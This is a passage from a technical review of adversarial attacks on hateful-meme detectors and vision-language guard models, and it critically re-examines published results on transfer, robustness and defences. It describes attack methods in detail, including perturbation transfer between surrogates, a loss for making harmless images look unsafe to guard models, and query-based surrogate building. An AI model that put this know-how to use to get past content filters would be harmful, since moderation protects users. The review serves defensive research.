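Averaging across surrogates can only amplify agreement they already have with the target. If each surrogate agreed with the target on 52% of pixel values, the majority would agree on 54%, and the score would fall by less than 0.4. The five classifiers were trained to name objects in photographs, without any hatefulness labels, so they may have had little in common with the detectors. Pushing features away from the original also doesn't control which label the detector assigns. Making the picture unrecognisable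 to the detector may make a hateful meme look harmless, but seems less likely to make a harmless one look hateful.

| What the attacker has | Model used to compute the change | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Another meme detector | 44% |
| Public feature extractor | Faster R-CNN | 45% |
| Neither | Five public image classifiers | 12% to 17% |

### Changing image and caption together

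An attacker with only the training data succeeded most often by changing both the image and the caption. Evtimov and colleagues gave the target detector the altered image and caption they had already computed separately. This flipped 73% of correct verdicts for Concat BERT and 67% for MMBT-Grid. If the memes that the detectors had already mislabelled stayed mislabelled, accuracy fell from around 60% to about 16% and 21%, respectively.

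The separate rates do not add up to this much. An average of 44% for images and at most 19% for captions would give 63% even if no meme was vulnerable to both. The two changes probably often succeeded together on memes where each had failed alone. For example, if a meme scores +1.2, an image change that lowers the score by 0.8 fails, and so does a caption change that lowers it by 0.6. If the effects add, the two changes together lower the score to −0.2 and the verdict flips. Concat BERT and MMBT-Grid could instead have been weaker than average against altered images, but Evtimov and colleagues report that neither stood out when only one input changed.

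In *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, attacking both the image and the text lowered CLIP's F1 score only about one point more than attacking either alone. The attacks were probably weak, so this result is poor evidence that combining them adds little.

Choosing the image and text changes together might make them transfer better. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) studied vision-language pre-training models, which learn to match pictures with text, and found that existing attacks worked far less well when transferred to another model than when the attacker had full access to the target. It attributes part of this gap to the attacks making too little use of the interaction between image and text, and reports much stronger transfer after correcting this. The models performed tasks such as finding the right caption for a picture, so the gain may not carry over to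 meme detectors.

### What the averages leave out

Six detectors make 30 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, but Evtimov and colleagues give no rate for any individual pair. They say only that the surrogate was a similar multimodal model for image attacks and any other multimodal model for caption attacks. An average of 44% over three targets could come from similar rates, such as 40%, 44% and 48%, or from very different ones, such as 10%, 30% and 92%.

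The missing results for individual pairs matter because some of the detectors are similar. Late Fusion and Concat BERT differ mainly in how they combine the same kinds of features, while MMBT-Grid processes text and image features together in a transformer. A perturbation might transfer well from Late Fusion to Concat BERT but poorly from either to MMBT-Grid, and the average would not show this difference.

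All six detectors also come from one software library, MMF, and were all trained on Hateful Memes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of manipulated faces, separates four cases, in which the surrogate and target share both dataset and architecture, only the dataset, only the architecture, or neither. The surrogate results for memes cover only the case where the dataset is the same and the model is different. A platform that trained its own architecture on private data would share neither with the surrogate, and there are no measurements of that case on memes.

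Transfer rates also depend partly on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) attacked 100 target models from each of two surrogates, using identical settings. The surrogates had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random weights, but their transfer rates differed noticeably. Evtimov and colleagues might therefore have got a figure some way above or below 44% from the same surrogate with different random weights.

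### The same noise on several detectors

In many later experiments, researchers altered a set of memes once and ran several detectors on them, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with speckle and displaced pixels. If all the detectors do worse, they share a weakness to damaged pictures, but this isn't evidence of transfer because the changes weren't designed to fool a particular detector.

*They Said Memes Were Harmless-We Found the Ones That Hurt* (2026) applied four fixed changes to memes and tested eight vision-language models. It hid 20% of the caption's tokens, cropped the edges of the image, replaced words with synonyms, and replaced known hate symbols with similar-looking harmless icons. Macro-F1 fell by 11% to 15% for the unmodified models. These drops do not measure transfer, and replacing the symbols may change a meme's meaning. If a symbol was the only hateful element, the meme may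 be harmless without it, and a detector would then be correct to change its classification.

Two controls would distinguish transfer from a shared weakness. The first, which Evtimov and colleagues included, adds random noise of the same size as the perturbation. The second, which they do not report, adds the perturbation computed for one meme to a different meme. If these mismatched perturbations worked as well as matched ones, the attack's success would come from a pattern that disrupts detectors in general, and not from anything the surrogate contributed for each specific meme.

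No later study appears to have computed a perturbation on one hateful meme detector and measured its success on another. Vishwamitra and colleagues built their attacks on the same detectors they tested, and *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* attacks only CLIP. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* uses fixed speckle noise instead of a computed perturbation. The direct evidence on transfer between meme detectors therefore still comes from six models, all available in 2020.

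### What governs transfer in other tasks

Researchers have studied transfer far more thoroughly for deepfake detectors, which detect manipulated or generated images of faces. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 of these detectors for *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, combining six backbones (the main image network), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then used each detector to alter 2,000 manipulated images under a limit of 8/255, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each of two attacks.

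The first attack, AutoAttack, runs several standard attacks in turn. The second is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to find a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector used to compute the perturbation. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, and the Carlini–Wagner version 19.5%.

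To isolate the effect of each shared trait, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that matched in their other measured traits. The table gives the rise in the transfer rate, in percentage points.

| Trait shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

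Every trait that the surrogate and target shared helped the attack transfer, but which traits helped most depended on the attack. If this pattern holds for memes, the conditions behind the 44% favoured the attacker, because the surrogate and target had the same training data and the grid-feature detectors probably had the same pretrained image network too. The rates themselves are not comparable, because the limits, tasks and attacks differ.

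A shared image encoder seems especially important for transfer. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images by running PGD on each, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and trying the resulting images on the other six. Attacks built on one CLIP-based detector fooled the other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time. Attacks between two of the non-CLIP detectors succeeded more than 93% of the time, but attacks built on those two fooled two of the CLIP-based detectors at most 9.9% of the time.

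*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found even less transfer between four guard models, which screen images and text for unsafe content. Images altered to look unsafe to one model fooled that model 75.6% to 85.9% of the time and the others 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The paper attributes this to the models' different image encoders. But in its scenario, the attacker is a rival company that wants to disrupt a competitor's filter without affecting its own, so low transfer suits the attacker and the attack did not try to maximise it.

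Many specialist meme detectors keep CLIP's public encoders unchanged. The results for AI-generated images suggest that a perturbation could transfer well between meme detectors that use the same version of CLIP, and poorly to a vision-language model with a different encoder. Nobody has measured either kind of transfer on memes.

Even when the average transfer rate is low, an attacker can gain a lot by trying many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any of the other 59 detectors, with either attack, fooled the target. An average of 96.4% of images were vulnerable. When they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or all of its training data, the figure was still 64.5%.

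Much of this increase comes from the number of attempts. At AutoAttack's average success rate of 7.2%, 59 independent attempts would succeed at least once for about 99% of images. The measured figure for AutoAttack alone was 91.9%. An attacker would need to see how the target classified each attempt to know which had worked, so Mamede and colleagues present these figures as upper bounds. An attacker who posts a meme once, without feedback, has a success rate closer to the average for a single surrogate.

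An attacker can also use feedback from the target to build the surrogate. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on detectors of hateful text. In these experiments, the attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the target's answers, then computes attacks on the surrogate offline. The surrogates copied the targets closely, and the attacks transferred even when the attacker had trained the surrogate on different data. Evtimov and colleagues trained their surrogates on the original dataset rather than on the target's answers, so their transfer rates do not cover this method.

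## Are newer detectors harder to fool?

The six detectors in the transfer experiments by Evtimov and colleagues were at most 63.2% accurate. Newer detectors are much more accurate on unaltered memes, but that does not make them resistant to attack. Researchers have tested them mostly with weak alterations, and have used stronger attacks on models that screen images in general.

### What replaced the 2020 models

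MemeCLIP, by Shah and colleagues, shows how a detector can be built on CLIP. CLIP's frozen encoders turn the image and the caption into two lists of 768 numbers. Small trainable layers adapt each list to the task and lengthen it to 1,024 numbers, *a* for the image and *b* for the caption. MemeCLIP then multiplies the lists entry by entry,

*m*_k = *a*_k × *b*_k

and compares the result with a stored list for each label. It is 76.1% accurate on PrideMM, the dataset of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement that Shah and colleagues collected. Because of the multiplication, an attacker who shifts the image's numbers changes every product, even if the caption stays the same.

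MemeBLIP2 (2025) takes a similar approach with BLIP-2, a public model that connects a frozen image encoder to a language model. Other developers fine-tune a whole vision-language model. *Learn Before You Judge* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a public model with about 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model scored 83.5% on Hateful Memes, close to the trained human annotators' 84.7%, and 80.3% on PrideMM. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored only 63.4% and 58.2%, so a newer model is not automatically a better detector.

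Attack results are easier to interpret when the detector is more accurate. In the crude model used earlier, where a detector recognises some memes and guesses the rest, lucky guesses make up about two thirds of a 60% accurate detector's correct answers, but about a fifth of an 83.5% accurate detector's. An attack that flips 30% of the more accurate detector's correct answers must therefore change some that were not lucky guesses. But *Learn Before You Judge* compares detectors only on clean memes.

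Vision-language models also need written instructions, and changing these can change the verdict on the same meme. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on Hateful Memes, with and without three worked examples in the instructions. LLaVA correctly labelled a meme about the Holocaust as hateful without the examples, but labelled it harmless with them. (The paper's text reverses this order once, but its printed answers and analysis support it.) Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's F1 score on unsafe images ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the instructions were worded. Tests of altered memes therefore have to keep the instructions fixed, so that their effect isn't counted as the attack's.

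### Seven alterations on PrideMM

Tong and colleagues tested MemeCLIP, MemeBLIP2 and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI vision-language model that has since been superseded. They altered the captions of the PrideMM test memes in four ways and the images in three, and used no altered memes in training.

The caption changes were typos, HotFlip edits, universal triggers and back-translation. One image change was a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed pixel pattern meant to cause errors on many different images. The others were a standard set of fifteen corruptions, such as blur and noise, and AugMix, which chains simple distortions at random and mixes the results.

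| Alteration | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (image tests) | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Common corruptions | 0.724 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| AugMix | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.748 |
| None (caption tests) | 0.743 | 0.768 | 0.738 |
| Typos | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.720 |
| HotFlip | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.748 |
| Universal trigger | 0.725 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
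| Back-translation | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.732 |

The universal perturbation left the accuracy of all three models unchanged or slightly higher. HotFlip did the most damage to MemeCLIP, lowering its accuracy by 3.5 points, but part of that drop came from captions too garbled for people to read.

Tong and colleagues also tested the two specialist detectors on all twelve combinations of one caption change and one image change. The worst combination for MemeCLIP, back-translation with common corruptions, cut its accuracy by 8.0 points to 0.664. The worst combination for MemeBLIP2, typos with the universal perturbation, cut its accuracy by 7.7 points to 0.680.

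### How many memes were in the test?

Tong and colleagues state that they tested on 1,003 memes. At an accuracy of 0.744, the standard error would then be

√(0.744 × 0.256 / 1,003) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. But their printed results point to a smaller test set.

Shah and colleagues set aside 10% of PrideMM's 5,063 memes (506 or 507) for testing. The PrideMM accuracies that *Learn Before You Judge* reports for its Qwen2.5-VL models all correspond to whole numbers of memes out of 507, such as 407 for 80.28%. Tzelepi and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge*, tested on 472 memes after finding that 361 of the dataset's images were corrupted.

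Tong and colleagues probably used the usual test set of 507 memes rather than 1,003, which raises the standard error to 1.9 points. With 507 memes, accuracy can only change in steps of about 0.002, so only about half of all three-decimal values are possible. All 21 accuracies they print for GPT-4.1 and MemeBLIP2 in the combined tests are among those values, which would be extremely unlikely with 1,003 memes. Most of their other figures fit too, if they cut off some decimals instead of rounding.

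On that assumption, MemeCLIP labelled 377 memes correctly when they were clean, 382 with the universal perturbation and 359 after HotFlip. The worst pairs reduced the number of correct labels by about 40 for MemeCLIP and 39 for MemeBLIP2.

The standard error for a single accuracy doesn't quite suit these changes, because the same memes are tested before and after. If an alteration changes a tenth of the verdicts at random, the number of correct answers typically changes by about 7, so a gain of 5 is unremarkable. A loss of 18 probably isn't chance, and a loss of 40 almost certainly isn't, even considering that it is the worst of twelve results.

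MemeBLIP2's clean accuracy is 0.757 in the image and combined tests but 0.768 in the caption tests. An accuracy of 0.768 is not possible with 507 memes, since 389 correct answers give 0.767 and 390 give 0.769. If 0.757 is right, HotFlip lowered MemeBLIP2's accuracy by 3.3 points instead of 4.4, about as much as it lowered MemeCLIP's.

The back-translation results are also odd. Back-translation alone had no effect on MemeCLIP, but adding any of the image changes lowered its score to between 0.664 and 0.698. MemeBLIP2 fell to 0.719 under back-translation alone, but scored higher, between 0.736 and 0.742, when the images were altered as well. Both patterns would make more sense if the two detectors' back-translation results had been swapped in one of the tables, though nothing else in the paper confirms this.

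These doubts matter for the conclusion that MemeCLIP is consistently more robust than MemeBLIP2. MemeCLIP lost less accuracy in nine of the twelve combined tests, and the three exceptions all involve back-translation. Its average loss, recalculated from the individual results, was 3.1 points (the printed average is 2.9), compared with 3.7 for MemeBLIP2, a difference of three memes.

### Where did the universal perturbation come from?

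Someone who computes a universal perturbation looks for a single pattern δ, within the limit |δ_j| ≤ ε, such that

*f*(*v* + δ, *t*) ≠ *f*(*v*, *t*)

for as many memes as possible. The search needs a model *f*, and Tong and colleagues do not name the one they used. They call the perturbation a "white-box" attack but give neither its source nor the limit ε.

We can't conclude much about transfer from this result without knowing which model the pattern was computed on. If it was MemeCLIP, then MemeCLIP withstood an attack with full access to it, and the attack failed to transfer to the other two models. If it was an ordinary image classifier, the attack transferred to none of the three. That would be unsurprising, because Evtimov and colleagues flipped only 12% to 17% of correct verdicts with patterns computed on five public classifiers, even though they computed a new pattern for every meme.

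The clearest case is GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not published its weights and the pattern must therefore have come from another model. But Tong and colleagues do not show that the pattern fooled the model it came from, so it might have been ineffective there too.

Accuracy could also hide a real effect. A fixed pattern may push every meme towards the same label, whereas PGD pushes each meme away from its true one. Suppose a detector catches 185 of 250 hateful memes and clears 192 of 257 harmless ones, for 377 correct answers. A pattern that lowers every score might make it miss 30 more hateful memes and stop wrongly flagging 30 harmless ones. It would still give 377 correct answers, but it would miss 95 hateful memes instead of 65. AUC, which Tong and colleagues also report, would not change if every score fell by the same amount.

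The universal triggers have the same two problems. Tong and colleagues print "owz azn kii" as an example but do not name the classifier they used to find it. Wallace and colleagues measured the effect of their triggers on each class separately. A trigger that pushed every verdict toward one class would look much weaker on a mix of hateful and harmless memes.

### Explanations that don't hold up

MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2 both have frozen image encoders, so this part of their design can't explain MemeCLIP's supposed robustness. Tong and colleagues attribute that robustness partly to MemeCLIP's "trainable vision stack", which they contrast with MemeBLIP2's frozen image encoder. But Shah and colleagues froze both of MemeCLIP's encoders, as Tong and colleagues note in their introduction.

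Their mathematical argument has a more basic flaw. When CLIP's training has finished, the derivative of its training loss with respect to the weights θ is close to zero. From this they infer that the derivative of the image features *g* with respect to the pixels is small too, so that

‖*g*(*v* + δ) − *g*(*v*)‖ ≤ ‖∇_v *g*‖ ‖δ‖ ≈ 0

and a small perturbation barely moves the features. But the two derivatives measure different things. A linear detector can be fully trained and still have a weight of 0.001 on each pixel value, and in the earlier example such weights were enough for an attack to succeed. The experiments by Qu and colleagues contradict the inference directly. Four of their older image classifiers use CLIP's image encoder, and PGD cut the robust accuracy of each to 0.002 or less.

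Tong and colleagues also make an impossible claim about earlier research on transfer. They write that the papers on HotFlip and universal triggers demonstrated caption attacks that transfer to CLIP-based models. Those papers date from 2017 and 2019, and OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, so only later work could have tested this. Tong and colleagues don't cite Evtimov and colleagues, who had measured transfer between meme detectors.

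### Is the image or the caption easier to attack?

Tong and colleagues concluded that captions are the greater source of vulnerability, while Evtimov and colleagues found that image attacks worked far better. Their findings differ mainly because they altered the images in different ways.

Evtimov and colleagues used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for every image, but for captions they only searched through random edits. Tong and colleagues altered images with one fixed pattern and general-purpose distortions, none computed for the individual meme, but their caption attacks included HotFlip edits, which an attacker chooses separately for each text. Each study found more weakness in whichever input, image or caption, it had attacked more carefully.

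The results agree when the changes are untargeted. Evtimov and colleagues found that random caption edits flipped 9% to 15% of correct verdicts, while random image noise flipped 5% to 8%. Among the changes Tong and colleagues made without computing them from a model, typos lowered MemeCLIP's score by 2.2 points and common image corruptions lowered it by 2.0. Untargeted damage to captions therefore seems to harm detection at least as much as untargeted damage to images, but an attacker who can compute changes gains more from altering the image.

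To support their conclusion, Tong and colleagues also ran MemeCLIP with one input removed. It was 58.9% accurate with only the caption and 48.5% accurate with only the image, which is no better than guessing. They infer that it draws most of its information from the caption. However, MemeCLIP's classifier was trained on image numbers multiplied by caption numbers, so removing either gives it a kind of input it has never seen, which may partly explain the low scores.

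Shah and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by training a separate classifier for each input. A classifier with CLIP's image encoder was 70.0% accurate on PrideMM, and one with CLIP's text encoder was 68.6%. According to Shah and colleagues, image classifiers do well because they can pick up the meaning of the words drawn in the picture.

A model's ability to read text in images complicates every test that alters only the caption string. When Tong and colleagues scrambled a caption, the picture still showed the original words. A model that can read those words could ignore the scrambled version, which might be one reason HotFlip did not reduce GPT-4.1's performance. The model would lose this advantage if someone posted the meme with the scrambled caption drawn on it.

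### Vision-language models under a computed attack

Qu and colleagues provide older but stronger evidence on whether vision-language models resist attacks. Their 2024 study of unsafe images compared five conventional classifiers with two public vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which they did not fine-tune for the task. They gave each vision-language model three differently worded instructions, used a small language model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe, and took the majority label.

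Qu and colleagues also adapted the attack to push a vision-language model towards the opposite verdict, because pushing it away from the correct answer might only make it write something irrelevant. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the verdict. The table gives robust accuracy on real-world images at ε = 0.01.

| Change to the image | Five older classifiers | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
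|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| FGSM (one step) | 0.105 to 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.621 |
| PGD | 0.000 to 0.002 | 0.712 | 0.472 |
| DeepFool | 0.047 to 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.163 |
| Average of all four | 0.299 to 0.507 | 0.725 | 0.563 |

Qu and colleagues conclude from the averages that vision-language models are more robust. The conclusion still holds if we exclude Gaussian noise, which was nearly harmless. The averages are then 0.65 for LLaVA, 0.42 for InstructBLIP and at most 0.34 for the others. Results on AI-generated images were similar, with averages of 0.63 to 0.67 for the two vision-language models and 0.29 to 0.44 for the older classifiers.

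An attacker would use whichever attack worked best. DeepFool worked best against LLaVA, leaving a robust accuracy of 0.458. Against InstructBLIP, it left 0.163. The true robust accuracy under this limit can only be the same or lower for each model, since PGD or FGSM may have succeeded on some images where DeepFool failed.

PGD was probably far from the best possible attack on LLaVA. With 100 steps, it lowered robust accuracy by only 7 points more than FGSM did with one. On the older classifiers, the extra steps cut robust accuracy from as high as 0.707 to almost zero. DeepFool also found successful changes within the same limit for many images on which PGD had failed. Some of LLaVA's apparent robustness may therefore be due to PGD being poorly suited to it.

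Fine-tuning seemed to help even more. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on their own labelled images, none of them attacked. On held-out images from the same dataset, its robust accuracy was 0.926 under PGD and 0.936 under DeepFool. This looks encouraging for meme detectors, because many of the best are also fine-tuned vision-language models. But the limit on changes to pixel values was only 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 levels in an image file.

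### Harmless images that guard models reject

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a study presented at the data mining conference KDD in 2026, describes a much heavier attack on fine-tuned vision-language models. It targeted four public guard models, which check a user's image and written request before another model answers. The attack made harmless photographs look unsafe to the guard models, using perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255 and 2,000 steps by default.

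The attacker in this study does not know what request a user will send with the picture. The attack therefore lowers a loss with two parts:

*L* = −log *p*(unsafe | *v*′, *t*) − λ log [ (1/*N*) Σ_j exp(cos(*g*(*v*′), *z*_j) / τ) ]

The first part falls as the guard becomes more likely to output "unsafe" for the altered image *v*′ paired with a sample request *t*. The second falls as the image's features *g*(*v*′) become more like the features *z*_j of *N* images that are actually unsafe. The function cos measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches count, and λ sets the weight of the second part.

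The attack succeeded on 38% of photographs when it used one unsafe image, 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. Matching a single picture may copy its incidental colours and textures along with whatever the guard treats as unsafe. The extractor attack by Evtimov and colleagues also matched a single picture. Matching many harmless memes might therefore hide a hateful one better, but the guard study did not test the attack in that direction.

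The researchers took 100 photographs from each of two collections of everyday scenes. These are the success rates for the first collection, whose photographs often contain text:

| Guard model | Requests used in the attack, 8/255 | New requests, 8/255 | New requests, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.4% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 96.7% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 94.8% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
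| ShieldVLM | 92.5% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

At the smaller limit, the attacker's success rate was 14 to 22 points lower when the attacker did not know the request. Someone who alters a meme usually knows its caption, so the first column is the closer comparison with meme detectors. The guards misclassified almost every photograph in that column, which suggests that fine-tuning a vision-language model does not protect it from an attacker with full access, a limit on pixel changes that is a few times larger, and far more steps.

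The guards flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered photographs, partly because the researchers had removed photographs and requests that triggered false alarms. The study didn't test random noise, but its transfer results can serve the same purpose. Perturbations of the same size built for a different guard succeeded at most 3.7% of the time, so the high rates can't come from general damage to the picture.

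Perturbations transferred poorly even between related guards. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard come from the same developers and have similar designs, but are built on different vision-language models. Perturbations made for either one succeeded less than 4% of the time on the other. The guards' different image encoders may explain this, as the study argues, but the study includes no pair with the same encoder for comparison.

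The photographs contained no hateful memes. The attack could make a guard report a particular violation, such as violent crime, with success rates of 76.7% to 80.6%, but hate was not among the four categories tested. The study's claim that the changes are invisible is based on sample pictures and a computed measure of visual similarity, not on people comparing the images.

### Closed models and moderation services

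GPT-4.1 is the only commercial model here that was tested on altered memes. Its accuracy changed by no more than 1.8 points under any single alteration, and rose under four of the seven. Tong and colleagues suggest that HotFlip may have raised accuracy by breaking up misleading language patterns. A simpler explanation is that garbled captions made GPT-4.1 flag more memes.

The printed scores make it possible to estimate how many. GPT-4.1's AUC is almost identical to its accuracy, as one would expect if it gave a label and no finer score. In that case, AUC is the average of the share of hateful memes caught and the share of harmless memes cleared. If *E* is the number of wrong verdicts and TP the number of hateful memes caught,

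F1 = 2TP / (2TP + *E*)

An accuracy of 0.738 on 507 clean memes means 133 errors (*E*), and an F1 of 0.698 then implies about 154 true positives (TP). If about 249 of the memes were hateful, the same share as in the whole dataset, these counts imply an AUC of about 0.736, close to the printed 0.735. This match also suggests that the printed F1 covers only the hateful class, although the paper describes it as an average over both classes.

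| Test | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 38 |
| Universal perturbation | 89 | 41 |
| Typos | 95 | 47 |
| HotFlip | 82 | 46 |

HotFlip made GPT-4.1 flag about 21 more memes, 13 of them hateful and 8 harmless. Without the alteration, GPT-4.1 missed far more hateful memes than it wrongly flagged harmless ones, so flagging slightly more memes of both kinds could raise its accuracy. The net gain is only five correctly classified memes and could be chance. None of the alterations in the table helped hateful memes evade detection overall.

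GPT-4.1's caution may depend on its instructions. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-4 through Microsoft Copilot on 100 PrideMM memes and found the opposite tendency: it labeled harmless memes as hateful. GPT-4 was 70% accurate, while MemeCLIP was 73% accurate on the same memes.

Qu and colleagues did not attack GPT-4V because their calculations need a model's weights. To attack a closed model, an attacker would have to use a public surrogate or learn from the model's answers. The GPT-4.1 results are not a proper test of either approach, because the source of the computed changes is unknown and nobody adjusted them in response to the model's answers.

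None of these studies attacked a deployed moderation service. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* mentions OpenAI's moderation service as an example of a guard, but covers only public models. Qu and colleagues describe image moderation services from Google and Microsoft but did not test them. At the time, Google's service checked for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, and Microsoft's checked for adult and racy content. Neither service checked for hate, so attacking them would have shown little about how well a platform's hateful meme detector resists attacks.

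## Which defences have been tested, and do they work?

A defence should reduce how much accuracy a detector loses when someone alters a meme. Researchers usually report instead how far the defended detector outperforms the undefended one on altered memes. Part of that lead may come from the extra training or software making the detector better on all memes, including clean ones.

If *A* and *A*′ are the undefended detector's scores on clean and altered memes, and *D* and *D*′ are the defended detector's, the loss that the defence prevents is

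(*A* − *A*′) − (*D* − *D*′) = (*D*′ − *A*′) − (*D* − *A*)

which is the lead on altered memes minus the lead on clean ones. Suppose that a defended detector is 75% accurate on altered memes and the undefended one is 65% accurate. If they are 80% and 70% accurate on clean memes, each loses 5 points to the alteration, and the defence has prevented nothing.

### Contrastive learning and VILLA

Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine alterations that need no access to a model, and also tried two training methods that might make a detector more robust.

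Contrastive learning trains the detector to give a meme and an altered copy of it similar features. A software library makes the copies. It blurs the picture, adds random noise, changes the colours, flips it or turns it grey, and it changes the caption's capital letters, swaps in similar-looking characters or adds typos. For a meme *i* and its copy *j*, the loss is

ℓ(*i*, *j*) = −log [ exp(*s*_ij / τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(*s*_ik / τ) ]

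where *s* is the cosine similarity of two sets of features, and the sum runs over everything else in the training batch, including the copy. The constant τ, which Aggarwal and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the closest items count. Suppose that a meme has a similarity of 0.8 to its copy, and of 0.4 and 0.1 to the only two other items in the batch. The loss is 0.53. If training raises the similarity to the copy to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.42.

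This loss ignores the labels, so it pushes two hateful memes apart just as it pushes a hateful meme away from a harmless one. Aggarwal and colleagues combine it with the detector's ordinary training loss, which has to keep the two classes separate.

VILLA is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered inputs that keep their correct labels. It alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meme inside the detector, and leaves the pixels and letters alone. If *e*_v and *e*_t are the embeddings of the image regions and the caption, the detector learns to give the original label to both

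*f*(*e*_v + δ, *e*_t) and *f*(*e*_v, *e*_t + δ)

where δ is a small amount of noise. Gaussian noise worked better than uniform noise. Aggarwal and colleagues also mention three "adversarial steps", which suggests that the detector's gradient then adjusted the noise, but they do not spell this out. Small shifts of this kind resemble mild damage to a picture better than they resemble an OCR error, which replaces one word's embedding with another's.

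The third defence averages the probabilities from a detector trained with contrastive learning and one trained with VILLA. Aggarwal and colleagues tested all three defences on UNITER. The table compares each defended version with plain UNITER on the same altered memes, in points of macro-F1 averaged over the nine alterations.

| Dataset | Loss without a defence | Change with contrastive learning | Change with VILLA | Change with both |
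|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.82 | −0.06 | +2.27 | +2.52 |
| MAMI | 2.97 | −7.78 | −3.22 | −2.28 |
| HarMeme | 9.94 | −1.37 | +0.48 | +0.85 |

Aggarwal and colleagues claim in their abstract to regain performance "to a large extent" for certain attacks on two of the datasets. UNITER lost much performance only on HarMeme, where the combination recovered about 9% of the average loss. If macro-F1 moved in line with accuracy, that is about three of the 354 test memes.

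The combination helped against only certain attacks. On HarMeme, it recovered 2.56 of the 3.89 points that UNITER lost to a speckled caption, but only 5.08 of the 27.66 points lost to heavy pixel displacement. The combination made the score worse under four of the nine alterations.

On Hateful Memes, the combination raised the score by three times as much as the alterations had lowered it. That makes the result look better, but at most a third of the gain can be recovered performance. Aggarwal and colleagues hide the rest by entering zero wherever the defended detector scored higher on altered memes than plain UNITER did on clean ones.

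They give no scores for the defended detectors on unaltered memes. Scores on memes with the tiny added word can serve as a rough substitute, because that word lowered plain UNITER's score on Hateful Memes by only 0.13 points. On these memes, the combination scored 6.39 points higher than plain UNITER. Its lead averaged only 2.0 points under the other eight alterations, so they seem to have lowered its score by about 4 points more than plain UNITER's. On this dataset, the combination appears to be a better detector than plain UNITER, but more easily weakened by alterations.

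The pattern is reversed on HarMeme. The combination scored 3.3 points lower than plain UNITER on memes with the added word and 1.4 points higher under the other eight alterations, so it may have prevented nearly 5 points of loss while lowering the score on clean memes by about 3. Memes with the added word are a less reliable substitute for clean memes here, because the word raised plain UNITER's score by 1.48 points.

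On MAMI, almost every defence made detection worse. Aggarwal and colleagues blame the low quality of the images, citing their odd "bit depth" figures. But contrastive learning lowered the score by 4.61 points even on memes with the added word, so it probably lowered accuracy on clean memes as well.

Two choices may also have made the defences look more effective than they are. Aggarwal and colleagues describe all nine alterations as unseen in training, but the altered copies used for contrastive learning included blurred and noisy pictures. They also report only the best-performing versions of each defence, and they seem to have picked those versions by their results on the same altered test memes.

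### A gated correction for captions

Tong and colleagues found that altered captions lowered MemeBLIP2's accuracy, so they added a small network, the Text Denoising Adapter, to correct the caption's features. It sits just after the layer that prepares these features for the rest of the detector. If **x** is the list of features, the adapter computes

*g* = sigmoid(*W*_g **x** + *b*_g)

**u** = *s* · *g* · MLP(LayerNorm(**x**))

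**y** = **x** + Dropout(**u**)

LayerNorm puts the features on a standard scale, and the MLP, a small neural network, then computes a correction. The gate *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply to this caption, while the learned number *s* scales the correction for all captions. Dropout sets random entries of the correction to zero, but only during training.

Suppose one feature is 0.40, the MLP outputs a change of −0.30 and *s* is 0.5. With the gate at 0.1, the feature becomes 0.385, so the caption passes through almost unchanged. With the gate at 0.9, it becomes 0.265.

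Tong and colleagues hope that the gate will open for noisy captions and close for clear ones, but they used no altered memes in training. The adapter therefore saw no scrambled captions beyond any that PrideMM already contained. Nothing in its training rewarded it for removing noise, so it learned whatever correction helped to label ordinary memes.

They tested the adapter on the twelve combinations of a caption change and an image change. The accuracy and AUC below are averages across those combinations.

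| | MemeBLIP2 | MemeBLIP2 with adapter | MemeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.757 | 0.730 | 0.744 |
| Average accuracy on altered memes | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.713 |
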